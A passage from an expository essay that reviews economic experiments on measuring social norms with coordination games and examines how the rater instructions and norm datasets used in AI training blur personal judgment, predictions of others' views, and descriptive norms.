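Keeping everything comes out slightly ahead of an equal split in the standard game, but behind it in the bully game. Keeping $8 is the least attractive of the three options in both games, because it gives up money without gaining much approval.

Moving from "very inappropriate" (−1) to "very appropriate" (1) is a change of 2 points, which adds 2g to u. Dividing by b converts this to dollars, giving 2 × 1.858 / 0.656 = $5.66. A person with these weights would be willing to give up $5.66 to do something very appropriate instead of something very inappropriate.

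Krupka and Weber obtained almost the same figure, $5.68, from an earlier experiment by Lazear, Malmendier and Weber. In that experiment, most dictators chose to walk away with the whole $10, in which case the other person never learned there had been anything to share. Raters gave walking away −0.07 and keeping the $10 within the game about −0.8, although the dictator ends up with the same amount of money. This explains why people who would share if they had to play might still prefer not to play.

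The estimate was lower, $2.67, for an experiment by John List in which dictators divided only $5. In one version, they could also take $1 from the other person. When dictators could take money, raters were less harsh about giving nothing (−0.26 instead of −0.75), and the dictators in List's experiment gave less. Combining the three experiments gives $4.95, the source of the usual summary that people give up about $5.

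This figure depends on the amount at stake, so it is not a general price of good behaviour. It fell by about half when the stakes were halved, and Krupka and Weber expect the weights to change when much more money is involved. The calculation also assumes that the four boxes are evenly spaced, so that moving from "somewhat" to "very" appropriate matters as much as moving from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate". Krupka and Weber chose these scores for simplicity, and the participants' answers do not show that the steps are equal.

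### The same prize with a different question

The experimenter counts the ticks in each box and pays the raters who ticked the most popular one. The rules for the prize do not mention appropriateness. They reward raters for correctly predicting what the others will choose, and only the wording of the task makes this a prediction about what people ought to do.

In the garage example, most drivers drop their handbills and most disapprove of doing so. If a researcher asks a hundred drivers how appropriate it is to drop a handbill, and pays them for matching one another's answers, those who tick "very inappropriate" will probably win. If the researcher instead asks how common it is, and keeps everything else the same, the winning answer will be "very common". The first question measures an injunctive norm, and the second measures a descriptive norm.

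Schmidt (2019), in *Do Injunctive or Descriptive Social Norms Elicited Using Coordination Games Better Explain Social Preferences?*, ran the game for both injunctive and descriptive norms with 328 people in Heidelberg and Frankfurt. Half were dictators, who made ten choices between two ways of dividing money, for example €7 for themselves and €4 for the other person (option 1) or €5 each (option 2). Option 1 gave the dictator more in eight choices and the same amount as option 2 in the other two. The other half of the participants were recipients, who guessed what their dictator would choose.

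All of them then played a coordination game about the same ten choices. Some answered the question "How appropriate is it to choose option 1 in the role of dictator?" on the usual four-point scale. The others answered "How many dictators choose option 1 in the role of dictator?", with four possible answers from "a small minority" to "a large majority". Participants in both groups earned €10 if they gave the most common answer for one randomly drawn choice.

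Schmidt and two co-authors later published the experiment as Heinicke, König-Kersting and Schmidt (2022), in *Injunctive vs. descriptive social norms and reference group dependence*. Slides for a talk by Heinicke and colleagues give the average answers, again scored from −1 to 1:

| Who answered, and whom they had to match | How appropriate is option 1? | How many choose option 1? |
|---|---|---|
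| Dictators, matching everyone | −0.08 | 0.36 |
| Recipients, matching everyone | −0.08 | 0.35 |
| Dictators, matching only dictators | 0.23 | 0.43 |
| Recipients, matching only recipients | −0.17 | 0.39 |

When everyone had to match everyone else, participants rated option 1 as slightly inappropriate on average, but correctly thought that a majority chose it (dictators did so 64% of the time). The exact size of the gap between the two ratings means little, because scoring both "a minority" and "somewhat inappropriate" as −1/3 is a convention. The pattern of answers across the ten choices is better evidence that the two questions measured different things. Answers about how many people choose option 1 closely followed what the dictators had done, while answers about how appropriate it was followed their behavior only loosely. Among dictators who had to match everyone, the average correlation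 between a person's answers and her own choices was 0.59 for the "how many" question and 0.30 for the "how appropriate" question.

This does not show that descriptive norms influence behaviour more, because here too people may have assumed that others act as they themselves do. Schmidt acknowledges that the experiment does not identify causes. But the cause matters less for labelling than the fact that the same people, rating the same choices for the same prize, would have produced quite different data depending on the question they were asked.

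Even with the "how many" question, participants earned money for agreeing with one another, whereas the two-step method pays for being right about what people did. A participant who knew that 40% of dictators had chosen option 1 should still have answered "a majority" if she expected the others to give that wrong answer.

The prize would not correct people who misread the question, either. Suppose the researcher asks how "normal" it is to drop a handbill, meaning how acceptable. If sixty of the hundred drivers take the word to mean "usual" and tick the highest box, that box wins. The drivers who understood the question earn nothing, and if they learn the results and play again, they have a reason to join the majority. The same could happen in any labelling job that pays a bonus for agreement.

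Krupka and Weber considered whether their participants might have been reporting what people do. They argue against this because 83% of raters in the standard game called an equal split very appropriate. If these ratings were predictions of behaviour, most raters must have believed that dictators usually share equally, but few dictators do. This argument is inconclusive on its own, since people can be badly wrong about what others do. Schmidt's results strengthen it, because his participants predicted dictators' behaviour quite accurately when he asked them to. It therefore seems unlikely that Krupka and Weber's raters were simply answering the wrong question, although some may have let their idea of common behaviour influence their ratings.

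### Whose ratings a participant has to match

Schmidt also varied whom the participants had to match, and this changed their answers about what is appropriate. Dictators who had to match everyone gave option 1 an average of −0.08, but those who had to match only other dictators gave it 0.23, settling on a standard that suited them. Their answers about how many people choose option 1 hardly changed. Heinicke and colleagues had expected this difference because it is easier to bend a view of what people should do than a view of what they do. The effect does not always appear. Erkut and colleagues also had dictators in the standard game match only other dictators, and found no significant difference between their ratings and those of people who had not played.

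A clearer test of the reference group uses norms that differ between countries. Krupka, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *When in Rome*, asked students at a business school in the north-eastern United States to rate seven possible tips on a $10 lunch, from nothing to 20%, and seven times of arrival for a meeting in the library. They analysed the answers of 155 students, 109 born in the US and 46 born in 18 other countries. Each student rated the same list three times:

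- to match another student at the university
- to match another participant born in the same country
- to give a personal view, with no one to match and no prize.

For each list, the researchers took the tip each student rated most appropriate, or the average of any that tied. Students born abroad chose an average tip of 16.6% when they had to match someone at the university, and 15.6% when they gave their own view. For students born in the US, the two averages were nearly the same, at 16.7% and 16.9%.

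The change was larger when the reference group was a person's own country. Among the 42 students from countries where people tip less than in the US, the tip they rated most appropriate was about 3 percentage points lower when they had to match a compatriot than when they had to match a fellow student. The scenario, scale and raters were the same in both cases. On average, the foreign-born students' own views fell between what they thought their compatriots would say and what they thought their fellow students would say. A developer who asked them only "How appropriate is this tip?" could not tell which of the three answers they had given.

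The results for punctuality are in the same direction but much weaker. When each group tried to match its own compatriots, students from countries where people tend to arrive late accepted arrivals 1.8 minutes later than American students did (p = 0.059). None of the punctuality comparisons reached the 5% threshold in a two-sided test, perhaps because the groups were small, with 20 students from "late" countries and 26 from "early" ones. The prize was also small. The researchers drew one student for the bonus, which was at most $28 for perfect matching, so each participant could expect less than 20 cents.

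Krupka and her co-authors checked the ratings against independent descriptions of each country's norms, mainly travel guides. The tip that students thought their compatriots would find most appropriate was higher for countries where the guides reported higher tips, with a correlation of 0.40. The amounts agreed much less well. The guides put the usual tip at zero in China and Singapore, where 20 of the 46 foreign-born students were born, but foreign-born students who had to match a compatriot chose a tip only about 3 points below the American students' answer. This may be partly because the researchers used an average to calculate the most appropriate tip. A generous tip can seem very appropriate even where nobody expects one, which raises that average.

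The researchers also checked ratings of what people should do against information about what people commonly do (descriptive norms). One of the guides reported the "average" tip that service workers said they received, and the American standard for punctuality came from a study that asked when the average American would arrive for lunch with a friend. This may do little harm for tipping, because the usual tip and the proper tip are probably close. But in the littered garage, the same check would make accurate ratings of what people should do look wrong.

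## Does the coordination game measure what people think is right?

The coordination game pays people for agreeing, so their ratings describe a norm only if they use the norm to match one another. They might match on something else, such as a rating that stands out on the screen. They might also misunderstand the task or give the answer that suits them. A group with two norms may have no single answer to match on. Economists have tested all these possibilities, mostly with the dictator game.

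### A smiley beside one of the answers

Fallucchi and Nosenzo (2020), in *The Coordinating Power of Social Norms*, gave participants another way to match. They placed a face beside each of the four ratings, from a red frown at "very socially inappropriate" to a green smile at "very socially appropriate". In one version the green smile was slightly larger than the other faces. A pilot showed that people could coordinate on the faces alone. Participants earned $2 for picking the same face as most others, with no mention of norms, and the share who chose the green smile was 78% when all the faces were the same size and 88% when it was larger.

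In the main experiment, 773 American workers on Mechanical Turk rated the eleven ways to divide $10, either with the faces or without them. These are the percentages who called a gift "very socially appropriate":

| Amount given | No faces | Faces of equal size | Larger green smile |
|---|---|---|---|
| $0 | 4 | 3 | 5 |
| $2 | 7 | 4 | 6 |
| $5 | 86 | 81 | 80 |
| $8 | 38 | 54 | 53 |
| $10 | 37 | 53 | 52 |

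For gifts of $5 or less, the faces made no detectable difference. Participants could have coordinated by all choosing the green smile, but they followed the norm instead. They agreed much less about very generous gifts. Without the faces, 37% rated giving away everything very appropriate and 34% rated it very inappropriate. For gifts of $8 or more, the faces distorted the ratings, raising the share who chose the green smile's rating by at least 12 percentage points. A researcher who had only the ratings with faces would have concluded that most people consider it very appropriate to give everything away.

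Charness and colleagues report that a second study did not replicate the distortion. Fallucchi and Nosenzo's *Online Supplemental Material* describes that study's scale, which had three circles and a diamond. The diamond marked an appropriate rating for some participants and an inappropriate one for others. The first result may have been a fluke, or the smile may have given unsure participants a hint about how to rate the gift because, unlike a diamond, it expresses approval.

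Other researchers have tested cues that arise naturally, such as a well-known law or information about what other people do. According to Charness and colleagues, neither Krupka and her co-authors in 2017 nor Lane, Nosenzo and Sonderegger in 2023 found that participants used these cues instead of the norm to match their answers. The result for information about what others do is especially useful, because participants who matched on it would have been reporting a descriptive norm. Aycinena and his co-authors tested the neutral option that Krupka and Weber had left out of their scale. Participants seemed to choose it because they were neutral, and not just because it was an easy answer to coordinate on. Some of these studies were too small to detect modest effects reliably.

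### When payment changes the answers

Krupka and Weber ask participants for their own opinions but reward them for giving the most common answer. *On the robustness of social norm elicitation* (König-Kersting, 2024) tested whether this conflict matters by comparing six versions of the task with 1,228 people on Mechanical Turk. In four versions, participants could earn $0.75 for giving the most common rating. Three of these kept the original wording but differed in how often they reminded participants of the bonus after the instructions (never, once or on every screen). The fourth used a direct question about what most people would think. The other two versions paid nothing for matching, and participants gave their own view in one and guessed most people's view in the other.

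Average ratings were similar in all six. The rewording changed ratings of gifts of $0 to $3 in the first round of the experiment, but not in the second.

The narrow range of the averages weakens this result. They ran only from −0.10 to 0.56, whereas other studies typically report a range from about −0.80 to 0.90. König-Kersting suspects that showing the actions one at a time in random order narrowed the range. Careless answers could also have pulled all the averages towards zero, which would make the six versions look alike even if the wording mattered to people who were paying attention.

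Huffman and colleagues also found no significant effect of payment in a sample of 751 American adults. But both studies used the dictator game, where nearly everyone disapproves of keeping everything and approves of an equal split, so a participant who reports her own view will usually give the same answer as one who predicts the majority's. König-Kersting warns that the methods may give different results when personal views differ from social norms.

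Fallucchi, Fromell and Nosenzo (2026) tried other situations in a larger project, *Incentivizing social norm elicitation*, which included three studies with 5,114 people in the UK. In one study, 1,105 participants rated a doctor who ignores a beggar, a drug company that raises a price when demand grows, and a student who takes a lost wallet. About half could earn £1 for each rating that matched the most common one, which is a lot for a five-minute task.

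The bonus had little effect on how carefully people worked. With the bonus, 50% of people correctly recalled a detail of the wallet story, compared with 46% without it, a difference that could be due to chance. Paid participants were slightly harsher on the drug company (−0.87 compared with −0.79), although the researchers had worried that thinking about money would make people more tolerant of profit-seeking.

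The beggar story also tested for a competing focal point by mentioning an article that called it very socially appropriate to ignore beggars. The average rating was 0.29 with payment and 0.28 without, so payment did not make people rely more on the article's claim. Both groups read the claim, so the comparison cannot show whether it influenced them.

Payment did matter when participants had something to gain from their answer. In another of the studies, 2,512 people copied strings of letters and numbers and learned that they had done better or worse than someone else. They then rated how appropriate it would be to give a £0.50 bonus to the better performer. They were supposed to predict the most common rating, so their own result should have made no difference. Among participants who earned nothing for matching the most common rating, those who had done worse averaged 0.63 and those who had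 done better averaged 0.71. When matching paid £1, both groups averaged 0.67.

So payment can remove a self-serving bias, but the evidence is less solid than you would expect from the sample size. Nearly all of the bias came from one of the two unpaid rounds, where the averages were 0.61 and 0.72. In the other unpaid round, they were 0.67 and 0.68. The paid participants took part in a separate round, so people were not randomly assigned to be paid or unpaid.

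People may also change their answers to please the researcher. In the remaining study, 1,497 men rated behaviour such as sexism at work and were not paid for matching other men's ratings. Some saw a photograph of a male researcher and others saw one of a female researcher. Although men expect women to judge such behaviour more harshly, the two groups' ratings did not differ significantly.

### Participants who misread the task

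Before participants started rating, Huffman and his co-authors asked them how they should choose their answers. In the coordination game, almost half got this wrong on the first attempt, compared with fewer than 10% of those who only had to give their own judgment. In the study with the beggar, Fallucchi and colleagues asked participants whether their task was to give their personal opinion, match the most common rating, apply the law, or report how common the behaviour is. Only 57% of the unpaid participants and 60% of the paid ones chose the correct description. König-Kersting asked his participants afterwards whether they had been supposed to report their own belief or most people's. Across his six versions, 52% were right, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

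He then repeated the experiment and made people answer the question correctly before they could begin. At the end, 69% answered it correctly, but the ratings barely changed. In the dictator game, people who misunderstand the task often give the same ratings as people who understand it. A developer cannot count on this when a rater's own opinion differs from the majority's.

Even in the dictator game, the method affected how strongly people condemned taking money. Huffman and his co-authors repeated Krupka and Weber's comparison between the standard game and the bully game. When the dictator ended up with more than half the money, participants rated the outcome lower if it involved taking, and the table shows by how much.

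| Task | Paid for accuracy or matching? | Gap between giving and taking |
|---|---|---|
| Give one's own judgment | No | 0.43 |
| Guess the most common of those judgments | Yes | 0.36 |
| Guess the most common of those judgments | No | 0.27 |
| Match the other participants | Yes | 0.22 |
| Match the other participants | No | 0.17 |

People rated taking as worse than giving under all five methods. The gap was significantly larger when they gave their own judgments than when they played the paid coordination game, and the other methods did not differ clearly from the game. Huffman and his co-authors suggest that people who had to guess one another's guesses sometimes went by the amounts of money, which are the same in the giving and taking games. They think uncertainty about others' guesses explains more of the difference than confusion about the instructions. Nobody knows the true size of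 the gap, so the largest figure is not necessarily the best one. But if the explanation is right, the coordination game understates differences between situations, and researchers can be fairly confident in the differences they do find with it.

Even when participants were asked for their "own judgment", they were partly being asked to predict other people's views, because the instructions defined "socially appropriate" as what most people agree is correct or ethical. A participant who saw nothing wrong with taking money, but knew that most people disapproved, could reasonably have rated it either appropriate or inappropriate.

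### Ratings from people with a stake

A player who has just kept most of the money in a dictator game has a reason to rate that choice as appropriate. Erkut and colleagues tested whether playing the game changes the ratings. Of 114 students in Maastricht, 38 only read about the game, while 38 dictators and 38 recipients played it before giving their ratings. Each student could earn €10 for matching the rating of another student in the same role.

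The three groups largely agreed. On average, dictators rated keeping everything at −0.86, recipients at −0.84 and the students who had not played at −0.81. Their average ratings for an equal split were 0.84, 0.84 and 0.82. None of the differences was statistically significant, but with 38 people in each group, only fairly large differences could be detected. For example, recipients rated giving away all the money at 0.39, while both other groups rated it at 0.21.

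Personal opinions seem more prone to self-serving bias than ratings in the coordination game. Erkut and his co-authors contrast their result with an experiment by Rustichini and Villeval, in which people who had acted against their own idea of fairness later changed that idea to fit what they had done. The coordination game gives people less reason to do this, because a self-serving rating loses money unless others share it. The game may do less to prevent bias when everyone in the group has the same interest. In the experiment by Heinicke and colleagues, dictators gave more lenient ratings when they had to match only other dictators, although the dictators in Maastricht, who also matched only one another, showed no clear bias.

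### Two norms in the same group

Suppose two employees earned a joint bonus and one did twice as much work as the other. Their manager can split it equally or two to one. A hundred people rate both options in a coordination game, and each option receives fifty "very appropriate" and fifty "somewhat appropriate" ratings. With the usual scores of 1 and 1/3, both options average 0.67.

These two equal peaks could mean that everyone shares one norm that allows either split, and fifty people are more enthusiastic and tick "very appropriate" for both. Or there may be two norms, with fifty people rating the equal split higher because they believe in equality and the other fifty rating the two-to-one split higher because they believe in rewarding work. The totals for each option are the same in both cases, so only the individual answer sheets show the difference. The manager would want to know, because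 if there are two norms, either decision goes against what half the people prefer.

Charness and colleagues describe two ways to look for more than one norm in the same situation. Kimbrough and co-authors had the same people play the coordination game at different times and looked for patterns in their answers. They found evidence of more than one norm even in the dictator game. Panizza and co-authors asked participants directly. Each person drew a separate set of ratings for every norm they thought existed, up to ten, and then guessed how many of 100 members of the group would endorse each one. Participants drew four or five on average for the dictator game, although the task may have encouraged them to think of more.

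Researchers can also measure how unsure each participant is. In Schmidt's 2025 version of the coordination game, participants divide 100 tokens among the four ratings of an action. The rating that receives the most tokens on average wins, and each participant earns €0.20 for every token placed on it. Someone who puts 70 tokens on "somewhat inappropriate" and 30 on "very inappropriate" earns €14 if the milder rating wins and €6 if the harsher one does. Schmidt found that people complied less with norms they were unsure about.

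The tokens are an inexact measure of uncertainty. Suppose this participant believes the milder rating has a 70% chance of winning and the harsher one 30%. Her 70–30 split would earn €11.60 on average, while putting all 100 tokens on the milder rating would earn €14. She has a reason to spread her tokens only if she dislikes risk, so a cautious person will look less certain than a less cautious one with the same beliefs.

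Uncertainty about the winning rating is also different from disagreement in the group. Someone who is sure that 60% of people favour an equal split and 40% oppose it knows which rating will win. She can put all her tokens on that rating, and they then won't reflect the 40% who disagree.

Differences between groups' norms can disappear in the same way. Charness and colleagues cite two studies in which participants with different social identities, such as Republicans and Democrats, did not use their own group's norms until the researchers drew attention to that identity. This makes sense, because a Democrat who must match strangers without knowing their party has little reason to answer as a Democrat, and is safer using a standard that most Americans would recognise. A developer who sees similar ratings from both parties should therefore not conclude that they agree.

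### How the methods compare

Lane and his co-authors compared the coordination game with the two-step method and found consistent results. However, they had adapted the two-step method to use the same four-point scale as the coordination game, which Charness and colleagues note may explain part of the similarity.

Aycinena, Bogliacino and Kimbrough added a third method to the comparison. Participants divide 100 tokens among the possible actions according to the "relative moral worthiness" of each. They then predict how ten other randomly chosen people divided theirs on average. A closer prediction gives them a better chance of winning a prize. Suppose the averages for three actions are 60, 30 and 10 tokens, and a participant predicts 50, 50 and 0. Taking the smaller number for each action gives 50 + 30 + 0, an overlap of 80 out of 100. In the simplest version of this payment rule, her chance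 of winning is 80%.

Unlike Schmidt's version, this rule rewards her for describing how opinion is divided, not just for identifying the top choice. But the tokens measure only how actions compare with one another. If she thinks all three are terrible, she still has to hand out 100 tokens, and her answers may match those of someone who approves of all three.

All three methods identified norms that independent evidence supported. In the two-step method, people may assume that others share their own opinions, but the token method avoided this problem. In a model where people care about both money and norms, the coordination game performed best, and it predicted behaviour better than the token method did.

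Huffman and his co-authors got a different ranking when they used their five sets of ratings to predict what Krupka and Weber's 106 dictators had done. People's own judgments fitted best, scoring 417.8 on a measure where lower is better, while the paid coordination game scored 419.6. Researchers usually treat a difference of less than about 2 points as too small to favour either model, so this result does little to contradict the other study.

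### Questions that divide people

These experiments give good reason to trust the coordination game when people broadly agree. But developers most need labels for questions on which people disagree, such as whether a chatbot should write a joke about a religion.

Suppose 60 of 100 raters think the AI should write the joke, 40 think it should refuse, and they all know this. If each gives an honest opinion, the labels split 60 to 40. If each earns a bonus for giving the most common answer, the 40 have a reason to vote with the majority, and all 100 labels may favour the joke. In the reward model formula from the first section, a 60–40 split puts the joke's score ahead by the natural logarithm of 60/40, about 0.41. If the vote is unanimous, no finite difference fits best, and training will keep pushing the two scores apart until something else stops it, even though 40 raters think the AI should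 refuse.

If the raters do not know which side is larger, they have to guess, and the winning answer may depend on which option stands out. Fallucchi and Nosenzo suggest repeating the ratings with smileys to check for this. If the answers change, there is probably no clear norm. But the distortion they found did not replicate, so answers that stay the same are weak evidence that a norm exists.

The coordination game works better when raters are told which group to match. Groenendyk and co-authors used it to compare the norms that American liberals and conservatives perceive about policy positions. With 961 participants, they found that paying for matches reduced the noise in the answers only slightly, if at all. A developer could ask religious raters to match other members of their religion, and non-religious raters to match one another. This would reveal a difference between the two groups,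 but it would still miss believers who disagree with most others in their religion. To count them, the developer has to ask raters for their own views, and some may not answer honestly on a subject like religion.

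## What raters are asked in AI training

The economists' methods tell each participant whose view to give. AI developers have often not specified this, as in the rater instructions that OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepMind published in 2022. The models trained using those instructions are long out of date, but we can still check from the wording which of the grid's four questions a rater would have been answering.

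### Three pipelines from 2022

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 that was better at following instructions. For each prompt, a contractor ranked between four and nine outputs from best to worst. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) report in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* that contractors had to work out what the user who wrote the prompt wanted, and that during training they put helpfulness to that user first. Their rankings were therefore partly predictions of another person's wishes. The grid has no cell for such predictions, because it covers what other people do and what they think one should do, but not what they want.

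For its final evaluations, OpenAI instead told contractors to settle close decisions by asking which output they would "rather receive" from an assistant who was trying to help them. This question comes closest to the cell "What would you do?" because it concerns the rater's own choice. A driver with an unwanted flier might rather hear that everyone drops them on the ground, but still think a chatbot should tell people to take them home.

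The researchers also acknowledged that "we are aligning to our preferences, as the researchers", because they had written the instructions and answered contractors' questions about difficult cases. They had tested whether applicants flagged the same texts as sensitive and ranked outputs in the same order as the researchers did, with a flexible pass mark of about 75% agreement. An applicant who knew this would have had a better chance of passing by predicting the researchers' answers than by giving her own.

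In a separate evaluation of toxic language, OpenAI asked about both kinds of norm at once. Contractors read the start of a sentence, which could be rude or violent, and several continuations. They gave each continuation three scores:

- Toxicity, from 0 to 2. A score of 1 meant "slightly toxic, or could be considered toxic by some people".
- Relative toxicity, from −1 to 1, compared with what "you'd expect given the input".
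- Continuity, from 1 to 7, with high scores for text that it would not surprise the rater to find on the Internet.

The middle toxicity score covers both the rater's own view and her guess about other people's. If she finds a joke harmless but knows some people would object, she can justify either 0 or 1. Continuity depends on an empirical expectation, the rater's belief about what people write. Contractors then ranked the continuations by how well they continued the sentence in a "respectful, plausible, and non-toxic manner". After an insulting opening, the most plausible continuation may be another insult, in which case what is usual conflicts with what is acceptable. OpenAI's rule for this conflict was to give toxicity more weight if all the continuations were plausible.

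Earlier in the project, contractors also judged whether an output was "potentially harmful". OpenAI dropped this question because it required contractors to speculate too much about how someone would use the output. OpenAI replaced it with narrower ones, such as whether the text contained violent content (a feature label) or was inappropriate for a customer assistant (a judgment about what an assistant should say).

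Anthropic gave its raters more freedom. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) write that they mostly let crowdworkers interpret "helpful" and "harmless" "as they see fit". Workers chatted with a model that offered two replies at each turn. In one task they chose the "more helpful and honest" reply, and in another they tried to provoke bad behaviour and chose the "more harmful" one. In both tasks workers gave their own judgment, which roughly fits the "What should one do?" cell. Anthropic selected workers for the quality of their writing and did not screen them for agreement. Its researchers later found that their own choices matched the workers' only about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

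Anthropic limited this freedom by telling workers that "lying isn't helpful" and that the assistant should always be polite and friendly. A worker who thought a blunt, rude reply was the most helpful could not choose it without ignoring these instructions. Anthropic also sent some workers suggestions, including that they could treat factual errors as harmful.

DeepMind asked raters the narrower question of whether its chatbot Sparrow had broken a particular rule. Sparrow had 23 rules, such as "Do not make statements which are threatening". In *Improving alignment of dialogue agents via targeted human judgements* (Glaese, McAleese and colleagues, 2022), a rater saw one rule, tried to make Sparrow break it, and then judged whether it had, on a five-point scale from "definitely break" to "definitely follow". The researchers discarded "unsure" answers and reduced the rest to "break" or "follow".

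These are violation labels, which do not fit any cell of the grid. DeepMind had already decided what Sparrow should do, so the rater's job was to apply its rules. Some of the rules also required the rater to predict other people's views. One forbade endorsing views "commonly considered to be conspiracy theories", and another forbade statements that "could be considered harmful", without specifying by whom.

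Sparrow's raters also answered the question "Should the AI search the internet to support its response?", which fits the grid well because the answer is a personal normative belief about what the AI should do. But the raters may not have relied only on their own views, because they had completed practice tasks in which DeepMind showed them the correct answers and explained them.

### Datasets of social norms

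Other researchers have collected judgments about everyday behaviour, to teach AI systems what people approve of. For *Social Chemistry 101* (2020), Forbes, Hwang and colleagues had workers read short descriptions of situations and write rules of thumb, such as "It's rude to exclude others from a get-together". The guidelines asked for "cultural expectations", explained as if to a five-year-old, so a writer was supposed to report society's view even if she disagreed with it. Workers then answered questions about each rule or the action in it:

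| Question | What the answer reports |
|---|---|
| Which label "best matches" the rule's original judgment? | The opinion in the rule, which may not be the worker's own (no cell) |
| "What portion of people probably agree"? | A normative expectation |
| "How much cultural pressure do you (or those you know) feel"? | Pressure on the worker or on people she knows, which mixes the two rows of the grid |
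| "Where you live, how legal is the action"? | A fact about the law and how strictly the authorities enforce it (no cell) |

Asking workers what the rule implied separately from how many people would agree with it was a good decision. Workers could record that something was wrong under a rule and, in the next answer, that few people would share that view.

The labels for the judgment itself are less clear. They run from "very bad" to "very good", and the middle one is "Expected / OK", which Forbes and colleagues explain as "Normal; generally expected by society". Their examples include showing up to work on time, which employers require. But one rule in their instructions reads "The holidays are expected to be especially difficult for those that are grieving", and they record its judgment as "expected". Here the word is a prediction, since nobody requires grieving people to find the holidays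 difficult, yet the rule would most naturally receive the same label as showing up to work on time.

Developers used this dataset and similar ones to train Delphi, a 2021 model that judges whether a described action is acceptable. Ziems, Dwivedi-Yu and colleagues (2023), in *NORMBANK*, complain that such models assume the most typical context. Delphi classed yelling as inappropriate, for example, although people on roller coasters yell without offending anyone. For their own collection of 155,000 norms, they gave workers a setting and a behaviour and asked for circumstances in which it would have each of these labels:

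- expected: "required by duty or anticipated with high probability"
- okay: allowed, or moderately likely
- unexpected: "forbidden, stigmatized, taboo, or otherwise anticipated with very low probability".

Every label therefore combines an injunctive norm with a descriptive one. Often this does no harm because the two norms coincide. In one example from Ziems and colleagues, dancing is "expected" from a professional dancer, who has a duty to dance and very probably will. In another, a dentist who spits in the surgery is breaking a taboo and doing something rare.

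The definitions fail when approval and practice differ. Ziems and colleagues write that a waiter may not drink soda while actively working. If a restaurant forbids it but nearly all the waiters do it when the manager is out, drinking soda is both "unexpected", because it is forbidden, and "expected", because it is highly probable. A worker could defend either label, and a developer who saw only her answer could not tell whether she had based it on what is allowed or on what is probable.

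There is some evidence that people used different halves. Ziems and colleagues asked other people to check the labels, and one checker marked "honoring your ancestors" as unexpected for Cambodians on Cambodian New Year. The researchers attributed this to unfamiliarity with the custom. Since few people would call honouring one's ancestors taboo, the checker probably meant that it was unlikely. Workers also had instructions to describe "observable social life", which suggests descriptive norms, while words such as "duty" and "forbidden" suggest injunctive ones.

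### Questions about AI behaviour and about other people's views

PRISM, a dataset from 1,500 people in 75 countries, is more explicit about whose view participants should give. Participants rated how good chatbots' answers were. They also imagined instructing an AI and described the features "you believe the AI should consistently exhibit". In this second task, participants state a personal normative belief, this time clearly about how the AI should act.

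The answers were hard to interpret even when the question was clear. *What Do People Actually Want From AI?* (Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale, 2026) found that 49% of participants asked for truthfulness, while fewer than a quarter asked for any other single value. But some of those who asked for truthfulness meant that the AI should cite sources, some that it should follow expert opinion, and some that it should include unpopular views. Participants probably answered quickly, since the median participant finished the survey of about 20 questions in 13 minutes.

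Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also criticise the usual choice between two replies because it does not let raters separate what they prefer from what they think is good for the public. Someone may enjoy a chatbot that flatters her and still think it would be bad for society if all chatbots did. She might pick the flattering reply out of taste or the other one on principle, but the label does not record which reason she had.

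PluriHarms, a 2026 dataset, contains harm ratings on a 100-point scale. Like an answer to Anthropic's "more harmful" question, a harm rating combines a prediction about consequences with a judgment about which consequences are bad. It does not determine what a chatbot should do, because a rater may think that a cocktail recipe does a little harm and that a chatbot should still provide it.

In vicarious annotation, raters give their own answers and predict other people's. As *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* (2025) explains, Weerasooriya and colleagues introduced the method in 2023 by asking raters whether they found a text offensive and whether others might. Researchers have since used it to study disagreement over politically sensitive material, where a Democrat might predict what Republicans would find offensive. The two questions resemble the two steps that Bicchieri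 and Xiao used, but they concern offensiveness rather than what one should do.

The method builds on the "Bayesian truth serum", a payment rule that Drazen Prelec published in 2004. The rule is based on the finding that people tend to overestimate how many others share their opinion. Raters give their own answer and predict how common each answer will be, and they earn more for an answer that turns out to be more common than the group predicted. Suppose 40 of 100 raters call a post offensive, but the average prediction was 30. Those 40 raters score well for their answer even though they are in the minority, whereas they would earn nothing in a coordination game.

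Raters may agree no more when they predict other people's opinions than when they give their own. *How Inclusively do LMs Perceive Social and Moral Norms?* reuses 400 rules from Social Chemistry 101. For each rule, 50 workers had predicted how many people would agree with it. Agreement among the workers, measured by Krippendorff's alpha, was −0.03, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the level expected by chance. Alpha can be low when most items get similar answers, so this figure may overstate how much the workers differed. But Forbes and colleagues also found that women and city residents predicted slightly more agreement than other workers did.

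### Written principles and AI raters

Developers can also write down principles and have an AI system apply them. In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic kept human feedback for helpfulness but used an AI's feedback for harmlessness. Under one of its principles, which Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale quote, the AI must choose the response that "a non-western audience" would be least likely to find harmful or offensive. A language model, rather than a human rater, then has to judge other people's views.

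*Parameter Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2024) includes two prompts for AI judges that belong in different rows of the grid. One tells the judge to "use your overall judgement" about whether a response is harmful. The other gives the judge two answers to a question on Reddit and asks it to "predict which answer readers are more likely to upvote". Upvoting is both something people do and a sign of approval, so the second prompt covers both columns. Much of the first prompt closely follows the instructions that Bai and colleagues gave their human workers, down to the words "The most important part of the task is choosing", so the question is no clearer for the AI judge than it was for them.

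In Collective Constitutional AI, a 2024 project, members of the public, all from the United States, chose the principles, and a model applied them to individual replies. People in such a project still say what an AI should do, but they do so once, in general terms, instead of judging thousands of replies.

AI developers still relied on human feedback in mid-2026, even as they also used written principles and AI raters. In *Three Models of RLHF Annotation*, Coyne (2026) calls AI feedback a major new trend but human feedback the dominant method. Sepúlveda Coelho and Hale also write that most providers depend heavily on human feedback. They add that companies reveal little about the process, which makes the exact balance between human and AI feedback hard for outsiders to judge.

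### What the raters' answers are for

Vague wording matters because developers can use the same answer in quite different ways. Coyne, a philosopher, distinguishes three roles that raters can have. They can extend the designers' judgment to cases that the designers have no time to consider. They can provide evidence, either about facts or about what a community thinks. Or they can exercise authority, which means that they decide how the system should behave because they represent the public. Coyne suggests wording that would signal each role. Suppose 100 raters answer such a question and split 60 to 40:

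| Role | Example of wording | What the 40 dissenting answers mean |
|---|---|---|
| Extending the designers' judgment | "Which best fits company policy?" | Mistakes about what the designers want, which they may overrule |
| Evidence about facts | "Given what you know, do you think that this model output is true?" | Probably mistakes, if most raters know the subject |
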